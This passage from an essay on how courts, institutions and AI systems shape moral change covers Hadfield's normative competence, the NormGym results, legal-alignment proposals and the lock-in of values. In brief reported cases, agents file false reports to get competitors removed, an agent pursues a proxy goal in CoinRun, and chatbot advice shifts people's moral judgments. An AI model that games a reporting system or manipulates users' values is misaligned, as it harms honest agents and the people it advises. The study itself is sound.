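| 10 | 41.6 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 43.2 |
| Eventually | 41.4 | 41.4 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

The two averages always converge, and attitudes cover *c*/(*c* + *s*) of the distance between them, about 12% when people learn quickly and 44% when they learn slowly. The ruling has a lasting effect only to the extent that attitudes rise before people notice that most others have not changed their minds. If people distrust a court so much that they infer the opposite of what it rules, *t* is negative and attitudes move away from the verdict.

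Persuasion and replacement affect the averages only through *c*, so someone who sees only the averages cannot tell them apart. Replacement can be far faster for artificial agents, because a company can swap every copy of an AI system for a new version at once, which makes *r* equal to 1. If it does this every year and *s* is 0.3, average attitudes jump by the full 12 points within a year and settle about 9 points above where they started.

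The model has an obvious gap. Its agents never think of an interpretation themselves, so someone outside it has to supply the verdict.

### Classification institutions

The model also assumes that agents listen to the institution but doesn't explain why they should. Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* (2012) offers an explanation that starts from punishment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a miller cheats two regular customers. Each customer loses 1 by going to another mill. If both go, the miller has to reform, which is worth 3 to each, so each gains 2 overall. If only one goes, the miller keeps cheating and that customer loses 1. Each customer therefore wants to join a boycott only if the other does. But they may disagree about what counts as cheating. One may object to damp flour, while the other minds only short weight. Someone they both heed, such as a village elder, can settle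 which complaints justify a boycott.

The elder is what Hadfield and Weingast call a classification institution, since it tells a group which conduct is punishable. It needs no police, because its authority consists in each customer expecting the other to follow what it announces. Hadfield and Weingast show that collective punishment of this kind can deter wrongdoing without central enforcement, and that it helps explain why legal systems tend to have general rules, open procedures and stability. General rules let the customers judge cases the elder has never decided, and stable rules let them plan. Open procedures let them bring their own complaints, which gives them more reason to think the elder's decisions are worth enforcing.

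This explains some failures of official rules. White Southerners expected their neighbours to punish anyone who helped to integrate a school, and *Brown* did not change that expectation. The Manchu ban on foot-binding failed for a similar reason. But the theory explains conduct and perceived norms much better than personal attitudes. For example, the customers can enforce a rule against damp flour even if one of them thinks it is silly.

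Hadfield applies the theory to AI in *Alignment is social*. She argues that a person placed in any human community could work out its rules by watching what people do and what they punish. In her view, AI agents need this general ability, which she calls normative competence. She contrasts it with constitutional AI, in which developers train a system on written principles. She says a phrase such as "due process" has to be vague to survive changing circumstances, so it means little without institutions that decide who may argue, what counts as evidence and how to resolve disagreement.

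She also thinks AI agents will need digital institutions to tell them how people classify new conduct. For example, a local politician might ask an agent that chooses a shop's suppliers to drop one who opposed his re-election, a request that the shop's instructions don't cover. A trade association could do for such agents what the elder did for the customers. It could publish a standard against giving in to political pressure, have a panel of people decide disputed cases, and let agents look up the answers while they work.

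Competence alone would not make such an agent trustworthy, because an agent that predicts punishment perfectly can still break every rule that nobody enforces. A trustworthy agent also needs a reason to comply when no one is watching, which Hadfield and Weingast's self-interested agents do not have.

### Experiments with artificial societies

Some researchers have tried out parts of this theory on artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, put such agents in a foraging game with poisonous berries. The poison worked only after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. They did better when the berry was taboo, meaning that other agents punished anyone who ate it. When the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry, the agents learned faster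 and more reliably to punish violations and obey taboos, probably because they got more practice.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) continued this work and proposed using such simulations to study how social norms form. Their agents learned to punish before they learned to avoid being punished.

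Agents in the berry game had no authority to consult. *Altared Environments* adds an "altar", a visible object that represents the group's official source of rules. In *Normative Modules* (2024), agents built on language models joined a fruit-harvesting game in which several institutions approved or disapproved of ways to harvest. Agents with an extra component for learning norms worked out faster than the others which institution the group obeyed, and were better at ignoring an institution that the group ignored. But the researchers had programmed the rest of the group to obey a particular institution, so the experiment could not show how an institution gains or loses authority.

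Norms can also arise among language-model agents without any institution. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a survey, describes populations of agents that settled on shared conventions without central direction. The populations sometimes developed strong collective biases, even though no individual agent started with a preference. Another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that a committed minority can overturn an established convention. Mackie's pledge societies worked similarly. But when no agent cares which option wins, the choice is more like choosing which side of the road to drive on than making a moral decision such as whether to free a slave.

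*Law in Silico* (2025) comes closest to modelling how a dispute leads to a ruling and the ruling to a new rule. It describes a simulated society with judges, enforcement and a legislature run by a language model. At set intervals the legislature reviews the lawsuits agents have brought, especially those no existing law covers, and may then add, change or remove laws. The simulation can begin with real statutes or with none. Researchers can run the same dispute again under different rules, which they cannot do with historical disputes.

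*Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports an experiment showing that changing the rules under which agents communicate, take turns or combine their decisions can change what a group does, even when the agents' preferences, identities and instructions about payoffs stay the same. A different outcome under a new institution is therefore not evidence that anyone's values have changed, in a simulation or outside one.

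A deeper doubt is whether these agents are suited to studying moral change. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) holds that they can only mirror a social world that people have already made, because they lack the experience to reinterpret norms for themselves. The study assumes this rather than testing it, and the assumption may be too strong. Still, a language model's training data contain the arguments of Woolman and those who came after him. If simulated Quakers turned against slavery, we would not know whether they had reached that view by reasoning or repeated arguments from the training data.

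### Learning an unfamiliar norm

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing 50 rules that nobody could have read about. A language-model agent enters a simulated place, such as a café or a shop, to run an errand. The place has a hidden rule, such as queuing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door. Anyone who breaks it is marked with a red cross that everyone can see.

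The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule from its own mistakes and from how the others behave. The researchers then freeze its belief about the rule and test the newcomer in new situations. It succeeds if it completes the errand without violating the rule.

| Newcomer | Success rate in a familiar layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
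| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% |

Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, so the errand itself was easy. The gap between 44.0% and 90.7% for the same system shows that finding the rule was harder than following it. The human figure overstates typical human performance because it uses only the best result on each of 25 rules, with about four people attempting each rule. It shows that the rules were learnable, but not that people usually learn them.

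The agents' beliefs about the rule mostly improved in the first 50 steps and then stalled, although the agents kept receiving evidence. The beliefs improved most after an agent's own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all when others behaved correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that it must keep its distance from members of another group. It kept this belief through 173 moves in which others broke the supposed rule without punishment, and dropped it only after it was next penalised itself.

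Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' conduct, which raised its success on unfamiliar rules of the same type from 0% to 13.7%. The model still made almost no use of what other agents did. A system that learns mainly from its own punishments would be poorly suited to a community where mistakes hurt people.

The rules in NormGym stay fixed during a run, and punishment is immediate and visible to everyone. In a real dispute, people disagree about the rule and who has the right to punish. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can adapt to an established moral order, but does not yet test whether it can keep up with one that is changing.

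### Designs borrowed from law

Several groups have proposed building the institutional part of value change directly into AI systems. The simplest idea is to have a system reason from precedent. Caputo compares a judge's precedents with a model's training data, since both judges and models extend patterns from past cases to new ones. When several extensions fit equally well, a judge chooses by appealing to something like justice or policy, and alignment methods try to guide a model's choice similarly.

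He pairs Dworkin's legal theory, in which judges look for the principles that best justify past decisions, with constitutional AI. He pairs Sunstein's account of legal reasoning by analogy with case-based alignment, in which people decide a set of example cases for the system to follow.

Suppose a panel has decided that a chatbot may help an employer write a dismissal letter, but may not help disguise a dismissal for pregnancy. An employer then asks for a letter dismissing an employee who has just announced that he has cancer. The system has to decide whether this is an ordinary dismissal or is like the pregnancy case. To do that, it must first describe the old cases, and Levi showed how much freedom that leaves. But a divided panel can still agree on examples, as Sunstein's judges did, and it can add a new decision when the system gets a case wrong.

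In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose a broader programme in which AI systems could obey the law that would apply to a person in their position, use methods of legal interpretation for cases that their instructions don't cover, and copy legal structures such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. They value law mainly because it comes from public and accountable procedures, whereas private companies write the rules that AI systems now follow. A system that tracked the law would also change whenever the law did, without anyone having to predict how.

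Someone must still decide which law an AI system should follow. Gay sex is legal in Germany and banned in Trinidad, and a chatbot's servers, developer and user may be in three different countries. Kolt and colleagues suggest starting from existing rules on conflicts between legal systems. They also call legal alignment a lower bound, which is wise, because a system that only obeyed the law in 1890s Louisiana would have enforced segregation.

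Written principles for AI can be ambiguous (He et al., 2025). Courts reduce such ambiguity in statutes by using conventions for interpreting them. Under one convention, a general word at the end of a list covers only things like those before it, so a rule about "cars, motorcycles and other vehicles" probably doesn't apply to a pram. Similar conventions could lead different AI systems, or the same system on different days, to interpret a rule the same way. That consistency would be useful, but the shared interpretation could still be wrong.

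*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI and institutions have to change together. A platform that records a user's wish for friendship as "engagement" passes that mistake on to its managers and investors, and an AI system built to serve the platform will repeat it. The paper blames the usual ways of representing values. A ranking of preferences records that people once accepted slavery and later rejected it, but not why, so the change looks no different from a change in fashion. Written principles are too permissive, since any text can count as a value, including a slogan.

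Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models of value, which would record the reasons for a value and its links to other values, so that a system could tell a considered change in values from drift or manipulation. They concede that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

ProgressGym, a 2024 project, tried to learn the direction of moral change from history, using language models trained on texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century. Its three kinds of task require an alignment method to track values as they shift, predict how they will change next, or account for AI's own influence on people's values. Prediction is difficult because the forecast depends on which period of history is extrapolated. Extrapolating from American law between 1865 and 1870 would have predicted racial equality, whereas extrapolating from Southern law between 1877 and 1900 would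 have predicted ever stricter segregation.

The English dispute over marital rape shows how far these designs can disagree. In 1989 the law still contained Hale's immunity, with its growing list of exceptions, and a statute that defined rape as "unlawful" intercourse. The designs would probably have handled the case of the wife in *R v R* like this:

| Design | What it relies on | Probable answer |
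|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from precedent | The exceptions since 1949 | Add another exception, because she had left him |
| Obedience to current law | Hale's immunity and its exceptions | Keep the immunity unless an existing exception applies |
| Conventions for reading statutes | The word "unlawful", which must add something | Keep the immunity |
| Thick models of value | The reasons for marriage and for consent | Reject the immunity as inconsistent with them |
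| Historical direction | The trend in the status of women | Predict that the immunity will go |

The last two give the answer that the Law Lords reached, but a builder in 1989 would have had to choose which reasons and which trend to include without knowing that outcome. The first three would have been easier to check, but they would have left a wife who still lived with her husband unprotected.

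### How developers revise their own rules

Developers already revise the documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic published a list of principles in 2023, and Caputo notes that some of them came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 the company replaced the list with a much longer constitution, which explains the reasons for its guidance and which Anthropic expects to revise. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since first publishing it in 2024, and made some of the changes after surveying about 1,000 people from different countries.

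These documents are less like constitutions than their name suggests. The same company writes the text, interprets it during training and decides when to change it. Nobody outside the company can bring a case, and no separate court can overrule it. Kolt and colleagues criticise the choice of principles as often opaque and made with too little public input. Surveys help add that input, but the people surveyed do not vote on which principles are adopted.

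Publishing each version lets outsiders compare the old text with the new one, which Catholics could not do for much of the history of the Church's teaching on usury. But the comparison doesn't show whether the model's behaviour has changed, because a company can revise the text without changing how the model behaves, or train a new model that behaves differently under the same text.

### The case for generalisation by the agent

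Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who co-founded the company Aligned AI, thinks AI agents themselves lack an ability he calls value extrapolation. A system's training examples usually fit several different goals. When circumstances change and those goals would lead to different actions, the system has to notice this and extend its values in the way people would want. Armstrong has argued that this ability is necessary for aligning AI and almost sufficient.

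For example, researchers trained an agent to play the computer game CoinRun on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they later moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Both "get the coin" and "go right" fitted everything it had seen in training. A ruling about this game would have corrected that mistake without preventing the same kind of mistake in the next game.

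A strong argument for his position is that every ruling has to be generalised too. *Katz* concerned a phone booth, and only someone who sees what a phone booth and a tracking device have in common can apply the ruling to the device. An agent with good institutions but no ability to generalise would need a new verdict for every new device. GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.7% in NormGym suggests that applying a stated rule is now fairly easy, but those rules are about doors and queues. A moral term like "cruel" is much harder to apply than a rule like "leave by the left-hand door".

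Woolman's example also supports Armstrong's position, because an agent that only reads the norms around it cannot be the first to object to them. In Philadelphia in 1738, an agent with perfect normative competence would have kept quiet about slavery and perhaps helped to expel Benjamin Lay.

The American founders are evidence against Armstrong's view. They could generalise as well as anyone of their time, yet many kept slaves, as Anderson's account of the powerful would predict. Skill in reasoning also doesn't settle disputes when two ways of extending a principle are both defensible. Kennedy and Scalia each extended the same amendment competently and reached opposite conclusions about a 17-year-old.

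The two approaches depend on each other more than this contrast implies. A system that notices that its values can be interpreted in two ways could ask which one people meant. This requires both the ability Armstrong wants and someone with the standing to answer. The programmer can answer whether to collect a coin, but has no special right to decide whether a hospital's AI may withhold a diagnosis at a family's request. Pressman's doubt about individuals is a reason to ask such questions often, but it doesn't help us choose whom to ask.

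### Acting before anyone has ruled

Human institutions are slow, as shown by how long *Olmstead* and *Plessy* stood. Edelman and colleagues list slow renegotiation among the main obstacles to aligning AI with society, because regulation takes years or decades while technology changes much faster. An AI agent that handles thousands of requests an hour will meet most new kinds of case long before a court does.

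An artificial agent could stop and ask. Kolt and colleagues point out that agency law sometimes requires this of human agents, and it suits decisions that are rare, serious and not urgent. Asking would be useless to a care robot that sees a resident walking towards the stairs. The robot could instead predict what the relevant institution would say, which is what Hadfield means by normative reasoning. Prediction works well when the institution is adding another exception to a rule, as English judges did with Hale's rule, but badly when it is about to abandon the rule itself.

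When a prediction is uncertain, the agent can prefer the action that is easiest to undo. If a bank's AI wrongly asks a customer for more documents, the customer loses a day, but if it wrongly closes the account, the customer may lose a home. Preferring reversible actions is a sensible default, but doing nothing can also harm people. For example, Captain Newton's crew could have called it cautious to leave the law of slavery unchanged, though people would have remained enslaved under it.

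An agent's guesses can also become established practice before anyone reviews them, as Hale's sentence did. If millions of AI agents make the same guess on the same day, people may start to treat it as the accepted rule within weeks. Developers could limit this by marking such decisions as provisional and sending a sample of them to people with the power to reverse them.

A fast institution would still have to resist capture. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that when agents could have competitors removed by reporting them, badly trained agents filed false reports. In two of three simulations, the scheme removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. White voters captured Louisiana's legislature more thoroughly, by deciding who could vote for it. An AI agent that treated that legislature as its classification institution could not have detected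 the capture by checking whether the laws were general, stable and public, because they were. It would also have needed to ask who could not take part.

### When AI changes what people value

Agents in the small model learn from people, but people also learn from AI. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed participants moral advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both sides on different occasions. Participants' judgments shifted towards whichever advice they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. The experiment used an early system and an artificial dilemma, and it shows that such influence is possible but not how long it lasts.

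A court publishes one ruling that critics can read and attack, whereas a chatbot talks to each person privately and can adapt its arguments to them. In the model, a chatbot could therefore act directly on *A*, by persuasion, as well as on *N*. If many people consult the same few systems, this could also lower *s*, because they would learn what others think from the systems rather than from one another. In the table, a single ruling had nearly four times as much lasting effect when *s* was low, meaning that people were slow to discover each other's real views.

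Slightly stronger assumptions produce lock-in, a state in which a society can no longer revise its values. If an institution repeats the same verdict every year and never loses any trust, average support rises from 40 to 70 in about 48 years with the model's first set of numbers, and continues towards 100. Support ends up in the same place whether or not the verdict is right, and however quickly people learn each other's views. Real institutions have seldom managed this, since people stop trusting them, move away or are born to parents who disagree. An AI system that everyone relied on from childhood might face less of this resistance.

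A gentler version works by feedback. Some of ProgressGym's developers proposed in 2025 that language models learn people's opinions, repeat them back to users and so entrench them. Suppose the system that reports public opinion has a slight bias, so each year's verdict is the public's current view plus 5 points. With the same numbers, public support rises by only about 7 points in a century, but it doesn't stop at any particular level because the verdict rises with it. A survey in any year would show that the verdict was close to public opinion.

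### What would make a change legitimate

An AI system that refused to influence anyone's values would have to avoid most conversations about how to live. It is harder to distinguish manipulation from influence that people could accept. Edelman and colleagues propose that a legitimate change in values is one that people endorse on reflection because they have reconsidered what matters, whereas a change caused by outside pressure or manipulation is only drift.

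Endorsement after the event is weak evidence, however. A student who trusts officials more because of a new textbook will probably also approve of the textbook. Requiring endorsement beforehand is too strict, since few slaveholders would have agreed in advance to become abolitionists. It would be stronger evidence if people still held the new view after hearing how the system had influenced them and meeting its best critics. People who had been tricked would probably feel cheated on learning how, while those persuaded by a good argument would have no reason to feel that way.

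Anderson's test for new norms needs few changes to cover AI. The test is whether the people affected could object and whether anyone with the power to change the system had to answer them. A company may have good reasons to adjust its model's position on euthanasia, but disabled people who fear the result need some way to contest it besides buying a different product, though the test does not require that they win.

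If a country's schools introduced AI tutors in different years, researchers could also measure the tutors' effect on pupils' values, as Cantoni and colleagues did with China's textbooks. They would have to make the comparison before everyone had grown up with the same tutor, because after that there would be no comparison group.
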